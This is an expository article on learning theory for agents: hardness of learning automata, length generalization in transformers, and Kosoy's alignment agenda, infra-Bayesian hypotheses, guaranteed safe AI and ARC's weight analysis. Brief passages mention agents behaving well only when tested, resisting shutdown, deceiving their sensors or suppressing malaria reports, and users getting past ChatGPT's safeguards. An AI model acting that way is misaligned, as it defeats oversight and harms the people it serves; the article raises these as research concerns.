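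Offline learners learn from records that another policy produced. In 2023, Roberto Cipollone and colleagues gave the first offline algorithm with a proved guarantee for regular decision processes. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) reduced the data the algorithm needs when the environment is simple in a language-theoretic sense, and the memory it needs for long horizons. Both results require records informative enough to distinguish the states.

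Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, show how this can fail. In their maze, the agent first sees a cue, left or right, and can then wait or run. In one candidate world, running reveals the same cue again. In the other, it reveals the result of a coin toss. A policy that always waits visits both states that remember a cue, but its records fit the two worlds equally well, so a Bayesian learner's odds between them never change. A single run after a left cue could rule out the first world by revealing "right".

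Their algorithm takes a policy and two candidate worlds, each represented as an automaton, and runs the automata side by side on every history the policy can produce. It either certifies that none of these histories can distinguish the worlds or outputs an experiment that would. The usual assumption that the records are informative failed in three of their four test environments, and adding the algorithm's experiment restored it in all three.

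### Exploration is harder than prediction

Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, a counterpart of the VC dimension for acting. According to *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it gives both lower bounds on regret and a method that matches them. Like the VC dimension, it concerns how much data is needed and puts no limit on computing time.

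In practice, neural networks often make prediction easy even in classes where theory offers no guarantee. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) studied whether an agent with a good enough predictor can also explore efficiently in block MDPs. In a block MDP, the agent can't see the states of a small underlying MDP and instead receives rich observations, such as camera images. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, but the agent doesn't know the function that maps observations to states. It knows only a class Φ that contains this function.

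The amount of experience an agent needs is polynomial in log |Φ| and the size of the small MDP. But the general algorithms take time polynomial in |Φ| itself, and for a class of neural networks |Φ| is far too large for this to be practical. In the corresponding prediction task, regression, the learner sees images with noisy labels that depend only on the hidden state and has to predict the average label for new images. Finding a good policy is known to be at least as hard as this regression task.

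Golowich and colleagues proved that exploring can be strictly harder than regression. For any constant C, they constructed a family of block MDPs in which learning to reach every reachable state takes at least (HAS·log |Φ|)^C times as long as regression. The construction hides a noisy parity problem in the images. Regression reduces to a version with little noise, while an exploration algorithm could be used to solve a version in which the labels are barely better than coin flips. The proof assumes that if labels are correct with probability 1/2 + δ, the time needed to learn parities grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ. Unlike a regression learner, the explorer gets no labels that depend on the hidden state, and the data it collects depend on the policy it is still trying to find.

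This rules out a general method for turning a predictor into an explorer with a fixed polynomial overhead. A second theorem rules out an efficient algorithm for pursuing reward in all block MDPs, even if the algorithm can call a subroutine that solves the regression problem instantly. This theorem assumes that no fast test can distinguish certain scrambling functions from random ones.

Neither theorem implies that exploration is hard in every block MDP. For example, if the hidden dynamics are deterministic, a good predictor is enough for exploration. But outside such special cases, an agent's designers can't get a guarantee about exploration just by assuming that prediction works.

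## Whether neural networks escape the hardness results

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn every small DFA from random examples under every distribution. This limit applies to any efficient method of training neural networks, even though networks have learned grammar, arithmetic and programming from examples.

Neural networks can represent DFAs, but finding the right weights by training is the hard part. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that for any DFA and any maximum length n, some transformer (the architecture behind most language models) correctly classifies every string up to that length. It needs a number of layers proportional to log n, and its weights take only three values.

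There are three plausible explanations for neural networks' successes despite the hardness results. Real data may be easier than the worst case. Training data may include intermediate steps that the hardness proofs assume the learner can't see. Or networks may learn approximations that fail on inputs unlike their training data. Each has some evidence, and more than one can be true of the same network.

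### Learning from averages

In statistical-query (SQ) learning, which Michael Kearns introduced, the learner receives estimates of averages over the distribution instead of individual examples. Each query specifies a tolerance τ and a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. The learner then receives a number within τ of the function's average. For instance, a query can estimate how often a string has both a 1 in third place and the label 1. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, and its tolerances shrink no faster than the inverse of a polynomial. Estimating an average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² random examples, so every efficient SQ learner can be turned into an efficient PAC learner.

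Gradient training also works with averages. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, averaged over a batch of examples. How closely this matches SQ learning depends on the batch size b and on the precision ρ to which the program rounds its gradients. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, proved two results for inputs of n bits:

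- If b is much larger than (log n)/ρ², gradient training can learn only what SQ learners can.
- If b is below 1/(8ρ), gradient training on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples.

With ρ = 1/256, the second result covers batches of fewer than 32 examples, and the first covers batches much larger than 65,536 · log n. The difference matters for noiseless parity functions, which can be learned with linear algebra but not by efficient SQ learners. However, the networks in the second result are built to carry out a chosen algorithm, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn parities with linear algebra.

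### A hidden shuffle

A semiautomaton is an automaton without a designated start state or accepting states. The learner sees a start state and a word and must predict the machine's final state. In October 2025, Giapitzakis and colleagues proved that statistical query (SQ) learners cannot do this efficiently in general, even when every word of a given length and every start state are equally likely. This counts against the idea that hardness depends on an unusual data distribution.

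The hard family consists of N! machines, each with N states. Each symbol of the alphabet belongs to one pair of states, and each pair has many symbols. For each machine and symbol, a coin flip decides whether the symbol swaps its two states or does nothing.

The proof compares two machines that read the same random word from the same random start state. Each machine in effect shuffles a deck of N cards by swapping pairs, and the two shuffles together form a random walk over pairs of arrangements. Two unrelated machines would end in the same state with probability 1/N. Using Fourier analysis, Giapitzakis and colleagues show that, with high probability over the coin flips, every pair in the family comes close to this after T symbols:

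> |probability of ending in the same state − 1/N| ≤ (1 − 1/(2N))^T.

When T is at least 2N · ln(N!), the difference is at most 1/N!. The machines are then so nearly uncorrelated that the learner can get information about only a tiny fraction of them from each query. A learner with tolerance τ needs at least about N! · τ²/(2N) queries. For 20 states and a tolerance of 0.001, this bound is 64 billion queries, with words of about 1,700 symbols.

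Unlike the cryptographic results, this theorem does not depend on an unproved assumption. But it rules out only SQ learners, and its alphabet has about 487,000 symbols in the 20-state case. Giapitzakis and colleagues leave open whether machines with smaller alphabets are also hard to learn, and suggest that the problem may become easy when both the alphabet and the words are small enough.

The same machines are easy to learn if the data include the state after every symbol. Whenever a machine is in one of a symbol's two states and reads that symbol, the next state reveals whether the symbol swaps them. With 20 states, this happens at one step in ten. About 40,000 random words with all their intermediate states would reveal nearly every coin flip, and the learner would only have to record them.

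### What intermediate steps buy

Shorter problems can serve the same purpose as intermediate states. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of k lookups that alternate between facts in the input and facts the learner has to know. Suppose the input includes the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the learner also has to know that quarterbacks play football. In the formal version, each fact is part of a permutation of N items, and k of the permutations are hidden.

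If the data contain only full chains, an SQ learner needs a number of queries exponential in k or an exponentially small tolerance. But if the data also include chains with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on lookups, gradient descent learns the task from a number of examples polynomial in N and k, whether the short chains come first or all lengths are mixed together. The proof covers a simplified transformer that has only attention layers, about log₂ k in total.

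Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, asked how few intermediate states a learner needs to see if it can choose them. Their learner has to predict the outcome of T steps of a semiautomaton, and can ask for the state after any number of steps at a cost of one label. Let d be the Natarajan dimension of the class of transition functions, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels. For a fixed accuracy, the number of labels grows with T as follows:

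| What the learner labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Every state of each computation | At least of order dT |
| Only the final state | At least of order dT |
| Chosen states, after one division into blocks | About d√T |
| Chosen states, after repeated division | d · 2^Õ(√log T) |

The obstacle is that errors accumulate. A model that predicts single steps has to be wrong less than about once in 4T steps to get three-quarters of the long computations right, and reaching that accuracy directly takes on the order of dT labels. Their algorithm instead divides a computation of, say, a million steps into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. It uses boosting to make a model of single blocks very accurate, and then chains the predictions together. Applying the same method within each block gives the last row of the table, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of T. (The Õ hides logarithmic factors in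 the exponent, so the formula says little about moderate values of T.)

The full theorem bounds both the labels and the number of random computations the learner draws by

> 2^Õ(√log T) · d · log|S| · log²(1/ε) · log(1/δ) / ε,

where |S| is the number of states. It assumes that the true transition function is in the class, that it is deterministic, and that the next state depends only on the current state and symbol. It also assumes a subroutine that can find a member of the class to fit any set of observed transitions. For a small table of states this is trivial, but for a class of neural networks it may be infeasible. The pricing is open to question as well, because a person labelling step 900 by hand would normally have to work through the first 899. Rajaraman and colleagues reply that for some machines, such as those for modular arithmetic, parallel computation can find a single late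 state much faster than the whole sequence.

They prove a similar result for a learner that starts with a weak model and a checker that outputs only whether a guessed state is right. If the model gets each block right half the time, it will get 20 blocks in a row right about once in a million attempts, so training on whole computations would almost never produce a success to learn from. With their algorithm, the number of calls to the checker depends on the model's success rate on single blocks and grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. The checker must work on intermediate states as well as final answers.

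A learner can also reduce the number of worked solutions it needs by choosing which problems to study. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026), Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues let a learner request solutions only for problems that its current models get wrong. This reduces the number of solutions from about d/ε to about d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 99.9% accuracy, that is a reduction by a factor of about 1,000, though the learner still needs about d/ε problems and a way to check its final answers.

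### Extra labels that don't help

Intermediate labels help only if they provide the missing information. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) gives the learner accepted strings with every prefix labeled. The labels show whether the target accepts the prefix and which symbols can follow it in some accepted string. Sampling from a language model with a cutoff on unlikely words gives similar information about the model.

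For some rules, these labels are very useful. If the target requires the second bit to be 1 and the fourth to be 0, a single accepted string reveals the whole rule, because the labels show that 0 can't come second and 1 can't come fourth. But DFAs remain as hard to learn as before. The proof takes a hard DFA for strings of N bits and adds one more bit. The new machine accepts every string that ends in 1, and accepts a string that ends in 0 only if the old machine accepts its first N bits. Before the last bit, both symbols are possible, so the labels reveal nothing about the old machine. Only the label for whether 0 can come last is informative, and it matches the old machine's output on the first N bits. Any efficient learner that uses these labels, including a neural network, would therefore break the same cryptography.

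Well-chosen annotations can make a larger difference to what is learnable in principle. In Gold's text model, where a learner sees only strings from the language, no learner can identify a class that contains every finite set and the set of all strings. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, add to each string a trace that colours each of its prefixes. In Gold's example, it is enough to colour the prefixes blue if the language is finite and red if it is the set of all strings. A learner that sees red can identify the language as the set of all strings, and one that sees blue can always guess the set of strings it has seen so far.

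For any countable collection of languages over k symbols, there are traces with at most k + 1 colours that make the collection identifiable in the limit. Two colours are enough if the languages are all regular and infinite. Earlier results used the states of the underlying machine as the trace, so larger machines needed more labels. But somebody has to choose colours that distinguish the languages, and the learner has to know the colouring for each candidate. The theorem doesn't limit computing time or how long the learner takes to settle on an answer.

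### Longer inputs

Early experiments suggested that networks mainly needed enough examples. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2023) trained networks on randomly generated finite-state transducers. The networks learned each transducer completely or not at all, with a soft threshold at about 400 examples per transition. More recent experiments show that the type of automaton matters too.

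In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on 125 regular languages. For each language, they trained a model on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols to predict the state of the language's DFA after every symbol, then tested it on strings of up to 500 symbols. They removed information about absolute positions, so the model had to rely on the order of the symbols.

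Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. On other languages, it fell rapidly, usually soon after 50 symbols. The difference between the two groups can be subtle. For example, the language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa is in C-RASP, but the language of strings built from ab and aabb is not.

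Bad luck or poor settings are unlikely to explain the failures. For each language, the team tried many model sizes and learning rates, kept the configuration that did best on long strings, and plotted the best of several successful runs. Every plotted model had scored 100% on new strings of the same lengths as the training strings. The training data included every intermediate state, so these models had the information they needed but still learned rules that worked only on short strings.

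The machine for multiples of 3 is outside C-RASP, because each bit permutes its three states and C-RASP can't express such permutations. The theory therefore predicts that a transformer trained in this way on short numbers will fail on long ones. L*, by contrast, learns this machine exactly.

Other networks do much better on long inputs. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trained small networks to control a device that reads, writes and moves on an unlimited grid. The main type of network works much like a weighted automaton. The training data recorded what an expert program read, wrote and did at each step, but not its internal state. After training on 25 records of the program adding binary numbers of up to three digits, some networks passed every test on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely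 of 1s took about 50 million correct steps in a row.

The training data alone can't explain this success. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller that matches the expert on all additions of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Some of the networks were large enough to represent this faulty controller, yet in each group of larger networks for binary arithmetic, five of the six configurations reached the test limit. Something about the training favours the correct rule, but the researchers leave the cause open. No guarantee could cover all controllers, because an earlier theorem by two of the researchers shows that no algorithm can learn every controller of this kind from a polynomial number of polynomially long records.

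### Extracting the automaton

A finite set of tests can't show that a network is correct on inputs of every length, but an automaton can be proved correct at every length. Papazov and colleagues extracted automata from their networks. One of their methods groups state vectors that lie close together and treats each group as a state. GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that the extracted automata add and multiply correctly at any length, and the researchers verified the proofs. To apply this result to the networks themselves, the researchers have to assume that each network's state vectors keep following the extracted automaton on all inputs, an assumption they support with experiments.

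Extraction can also be misleading if it examines too few inputs. Da Silva and Yovine applied the tree version of L*, with random tests in place of equivalence queries, to a transformer trained to recognize balanced brackets of one type. The first version of their learner assumed that the model rejects every unbalanced string, and it extracted a two-state automaton that gave exactly the right grammar.

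That grammar is weak evidence about the model. With only one type of bracket, every balanced string belongs to the language, so a model that accepted everything would yield the same grammar. When da Silva and Yovine let the learner use the model's real answers on unbalanced strings, the automaton grew to 53 states, and the model accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced queries. This shows that the model had not learned to recognize balanced brackets, even though the extracted grammar was perfect. The figures don't give the model's overall error rate, because the learner chose its queries partly in response to earlier answers.

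### From one task to the next

Successfully training a network on a task proves that the task was learnable with that network, training method and data, but gives no bound for other tasks or even for longer inputs to the same task. Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of their controllers, a test length that settles whether the two always behave alike. For example, two controllers could both run some program for as many steps as the input has symbols, and act differently only if the program has halted by then. An algorithm that could always find a sufficient test length would therefore solve the halting problem.

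Bounds are possible for narrower classes. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) shows that if two transformers with fixed precision agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. So a trained transformer that matches its target on all strings up to that length matches it on longer ones too, if a transformer of this kind can express the target. Checking every string is rarely practical, since there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits.

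For transformers and regular languages, C-RASP is a partial answer to Kosoy's question about which class explains the success of neural networks. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the C-RASP languages, but the proof assumes an idealized learning procedure. For ordinary gradient training, the evidence for the link to C-RASP is experimental. Predicting success on a new task also requires knowing that the task is in C-RASP, and most real tasks have no known formal description to check.

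## What a guarantee about an agent needs from its hypothesis class

Neural networks succeed at many real tasks, but nobody has described those tasks as a class for which they can prove that a learner does well. The case for looking for such a class, as part of work on alignment, has five premises:

1. Trust in a capable agent should rest on a theory that extrapolates to new settings.
2. Such a theory bounds how much the agent loses, over a whole class of possible worlds.
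3. The bound holds for an agent that a computer can run.
4. The class contains the real world, or a useful approximation to it.
5. Some class is both rich enough for the real world and feasible to learn.

Kosoy's agenda needs all five. Other programmes that seek guarantees about AI need fewer of them.

### Testing, theory and time

Part of the case for theory is historical. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

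Testing might be enough without such a theory, but only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to intervene, it probably fails less than about once per million miles. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate might then no longer hold. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

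Theories also have assumptions that need testing. Kosoy thinks theory and experiment are most powerful together, even when the theory can't produce numbers by itself. She compares this to engine design, where it helps to know what heat and entropy are even if one calculates nothing. Testing alone seems adequate for systems whose everyday use resembles their tests. It is least convincing for an agent that can tell when it is being tested, because such an agent could behave well only during tests.

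A more serious objection is that the theory may come too late. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution, but she found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time, and most of the work was still ahead. Her group had two researchers and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year when she applied for money to hire a third, and the application raised nothing.

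In *AI alignment metastrategy*, Kosoy describes a "conservative" plan that begins by halting all other work on AI capabilities, as far as possible, while researchers develop the theory. This would give them more time only if companies and governments cooperated. Work on the theory might also speed up. She says many of its open problems are ready to be worked on in parallel, and AI systems can now find new algorithms and prove theorems. If the theory still comes too late, people will have to rely on testing, despite its weaknesses.

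### Bounding the loss

In arguing for regret bounds, Kosoy defines an agent as having learned a fact when it acts optimally given that fact. Under this definition, a regret bound over a class of worlds shows which facts an agent can learn and how quickly. She also points out that humans can write code and design rockets, even though evolution selected them for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions. To her, this suggests that a guarantee across many environments is a key property of intelligent agents.

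However, an agent can have low regret and still cause occasional disasters. *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a bound on average regret still allows single errors. If a medical agent gives a patient a fatal dose on 100 of a million steps, and loses its whole reward on each of those 100, its average loss is only 0.0001 per step.

The designers could make the reward reflect lasting harm. If each death halved the reward for the rest of the run, an early death would reduce the total reward in proportion to the run's length, and a regret bound that grows more slowly than the run's length would rule out such a death. But a fatal dose is a trap, so the agent would have to know in advance which doses are safe, or learn this from someone who does.

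### Agents that can run

A theorem about AIXI doesn't cover any program people could deploy. AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI companies, so that alignment proofs apply to real systems.

One objection is that deployed systems are neural networks, so a proof about an agent that learns automata would be no more relevant to them than a proof about AIXI. Perhaps theorists should study deep learning directly. Kosoy replies that deep learning algorithms such as transformers may already be learning the frugal universal prior. If so, a mathematical description of that prior would explain why networks generalize. In her funding application, she mentions that the theory could also lead to new algorithms that compete with deep learning and have strong guarantees.

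She considers deep learning theory a legitimate way to reach the same prior but gives it lower priority because academic researchers already give it a lot of attention and a breakthrough could make AI systems substantially more capable.

Researchers could test whether networks learn something like this prior by checking whether networks need less data to learn targets that score as simple on a proposed measure. The measures in Kosoy's 2026 papers would probably do badly, because they count a slightly noisy copy of a simple sequence as very complex, while language models learn from text full of irregularities. The number of states in a DFA also does badly, since it doesn't predict which automata transformers can follow on long strings. Kosoy's suggestion may still hold for some other class.

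### When the world is outside the class

An ordinary regret bound covers only the worlds in the hypothesis class, which will never include the real world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any class with an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it. Other agents make the problem harder, because if Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes.

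A Bayesian learner can become confidently wrong when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose it considers only two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, but the real coin is fair. In 1,000 tosses, heads could easily lead by 30. The learner would then favour the first coin by odds of 9³⁰ to 1, or about 4 × 10²⁸ to 1, and would expect 90% heads from then on.

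One remedy is to allow the agent an extra loss at every step, proportional to the distance between the real world and the nearest hypothesis. If this allowance is 0.01 per step, the agent can lose an extra 10,000 over a million steps, and more data won't reduce the allowance. Appel and Kosoy add that this approach typically needs a hypothesis that is approximately right in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions.

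Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, instead uses hypotheses that describe only some properties of the world. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explains that it borrows from imprecise probability theory, which had mostly been used by decision theorists and economists. In their version, a hypothesis gives each action a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent may observe next, where convex means that the set includes every mixture of its members. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution always lies in the set, even if it changes from round to round in response to what the agent has done.

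This suits a household robot, for example. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles, but people's behaviour can only be narrowed down to a broad range of possibilities and may depend on how the robot has treated them.

Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel by the stairs, which always earns 0.6, or by the lift, which earns 1 if it comes promptly and 0 if it doesn't. One hypothesis is that the lift comes promptly with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on what people in the building are doing. In the worst case, the lift earns 0.4 on average, so the best choice under this hypothesis is the stairs. The reward of the best choice in its worst case, here 0.6, is the hypothesis's maximin value. The agent's regret against a hypothesis M over T rounds is the largest value that the following difference takes in any environment consistent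 with M:

> T × (maximin value of M) − (the agent's expected total reward).

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also includes the hypothesis that the lift comes promptly at least 80% of the time, and this is also true, an agent with low regret must eventually earn an average of nearly 0.8. The agent can therefore take advantage of a favorable environment, as long as the class contains a hypothesis describing what makes it favorable.

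Appel and Kosoy extended the Decision-Estimation Coefficient to hypotheses of this kind. Their upper and lower bounds determine which classes allow regret to grow no faster than T raised to some power below 1, although the bounds don't match. Their algorithm maintains its beliefs with a method that imitates a prediction market. It then chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help tell the hypotheses apart.

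For worlds with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the new bound on regret over T episodes is about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3), so reducing the average regret per episode tenfold could take 1,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many under the new bound. But the algorithm that achieves the new bound isn't computationally efficient, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T is an open question. So the theory makes it easier for the class to cover the real world, but it doesn't yet provide an agent that can run at scale.

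The first implementation is much more modest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for decision problems with no states and finitely many outcomes. The agent stores only the corner points of each set, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. When the hypotheses left some probabilities unspecified, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents.

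The agent also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where it can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million only if a highly accurate predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Aryal and colleagues included this problem because standard reinforcement learning assumes that the world doesn't respond to the agent's policy, while real environments contain people and institutions that anticipate what an agent will do.

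The partial hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees nothing. If the robot's only true hypothesis allows people to do anything, its best choice may be to stand still. The class therefore has to contain a true hypothesis that rules out enough bad outcomes for the worst case it allows to be acceptable. This is a much weaker requirement than containing the exact world, but nobody has shown that a learnable class meets it for an environment as complex as a household.

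### Rich and learnable at once

We have reason to expect that some class is both rich and learnable. People and neural networks learn a great deal about the real world with limited computing power, so the world must contain regularities that are feasible to learn. Kosoy argues that a predictor with no knowledge of its subject must rely on properties common to data from many domains. She suggests that one such property is hierarchical structure, in which large patterns consist of smaller ones.

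The hardness results for automata, regular expressions and circuits are evidence against this, as are the simple worlds that contain a hidden password or 3-SAT problem.

These results concern learners that must handle every member of a class, but a useful agent may not need to. For example, the world contains encrypted messages, but an agent can treat them as random and still do most jobs well. A partial hypothesis could describe everything except the encrypted bits, and the agent would lose nothing it could feasibly have learned. This doesn't help when the reward depends on the secret, as with a password lock.

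Kosoy's sequence predictors are an encouraging start, though they cover only highly repetitive sequences. She sees no fundamental barrier to generalizing them much further, and says she has concrete leads for predicting random processes and for earning reward in interactive environments.

No known theorem contradicts Kosoy, but each extension has to add useful structure while excluding hard cases such as noisy parity and the world of switches and lamps. Her third paper suggests that saving memory may reduce expressive power even without noise or actions.

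The table below compares the main classes against Kosoy's four wishes. The learning column assumes a world without traps, and entries such as "by description length" give a natural way to measure simplicity.

| Class | Favours simple hypotheses | Rich enough for the real world | Feasible planning | Feasible learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computable worlds | Yes | Yes, if the world is computable | No | No |
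| Small tables of states | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small tables with partial hypotheses | Not built in | Somewhat closer | Yes, if the sets are simple | Modest data, but no efficient algorithm with √T regret |
| Factored worlds | By size of the small tables | Closer | Not in general | Modest data, given a planner |
| Partially observed worlds with informative signals | Not built in | No, if the states must fit in a table | Quasi-polynomial time | Quasi-polynomial time |
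| Regular decision processes | By number of states | No | Yes | If random actions reach and separate the states |
| Compositional polytope-MDPs | By description length | Unknown | Yes | Still open in 2023 |
| String machines | By description length | Unknown | No general result | Not for the whole class |
| Highly repetitive sequences | By description length | No | No actions to plan | Yes |
| Whatever neural networks learn | Unknown | Apparently | Unknown | Often in practice, without a proof |

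Kosoy plans to work towards all four wishes in stages. She wants first to find more powerful languages for sequences, then to extend the results to infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, and then to agents that can also run programs and learn from the outputs. The last stage is a theory of agents as part of the world they reason about.

By then, she expects, the programme will arguably have solved two problems. One is inner alignment, which means ensuring that a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on. The other is a version of the diamond maximizer problem for agents with limited computing power, which is to design an agent that produces as much real diamond as possible instead of, say, deceiving its own sensors. She thinks the way to a full technical solution of alignment would then be open. Her efficient algorithms so far belong to the first stage.

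### What the agent values

A competent learner can still have the wrong goal. Regret measures lost reward, so an agent with a badly chosen reward could have almost no regret and do great harm.

Kosoy wants a theory of agents in which goals can refer to facts the agent can't observe directly. AIXI's reward depends only on what it observes, but people also care about things they can't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria. An agent rewarded for fewer malaria reports could do well by preventing doctors from filing them. Allowing goals about unobserved facts makes learning harder, because ruling out traps no longer guarantees that the agent can learn to do well.

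The agent also has to find out what its user wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't reveal this, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy disagrees, and she is developing a measure of how much a system behaves like an agent with a goal. Her proposed alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which she describes as hypothesized, is meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. It demands more of the hypothesis class, which must include useful hypotheses about a person's mind as well as the person's surroundings.

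A capable learner may need to search in a goal-directed way to invent new concepts, and this search could lead it to pursue aims of its own, such as preventing anyone from switching it off. A strong regret bound would rule out such behaviour if the reward penalized it enough, so proving the bound for an algorithm requires showing that the algorithm doesn't have this problem. The proof may be simple for a learner that only adjusts the weights on a list of hypotheses, but it could contain most of the difficulty of alignment for one that resembles a large neural network.

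### Programmes that need less from the class

Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI approach has three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands. The guarantee may concern a single world model, so nobody has to prove that an agent would learn well in every world of a large class.

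This approach needs a learnable class if its world model has to be learned. Engineers can write a model by hand for an aircraft controller, but they would probably need machine learning to produce one for an AI that interacts with people or the economy. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian learning is typically intractable, but hope that neural networks and sampling methods can approximate it. They also propose describing each person by a set of possible behaviours, much as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis would, because a highly accurate model of a human would itself be a general AI.

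Some critics think the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a good reason to think such a model can exist, but people would also have to understand it well enough to check it.

They also suggest that the guarantee account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million.

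The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts with a network's weights rather than a class of worlds. According to one of its researchers, it wants to use the weights to estimate how often the network would behave catastrophically, and then train the network to lower that estimate. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 99.9% chance of missing the problem, but an analysis of the weights might reveal it without finding such an input. For a simple kind of network with random weights and normally distributed inputs, ARC has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does.

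Trained networks are harder to analyse than random ones because training adds structure. Cryptography is also an obstacle, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, ARC's analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms, but its researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use that structure.

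ARC probably also needs something like a hypothesis class, to estimate from samples what inputs the network will receive in use. This requirement is milder than Kosoy's because it concerns the distribution of inputs, not how the world responds to an agent. ARC has spent little time recently on what the AI should be aligned to.

Most of AISI's list concerns deep learning, including how training choices shape what a network learns and why good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. But one item describes almost exactly what Kosoy is looking for: a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows planning and regret calculations in time polynomial in description length. It lists string machines and compositional polytope-MDPs as possible languages. Researchers would first have to find a restricted version of string machines that is feasible to learn.
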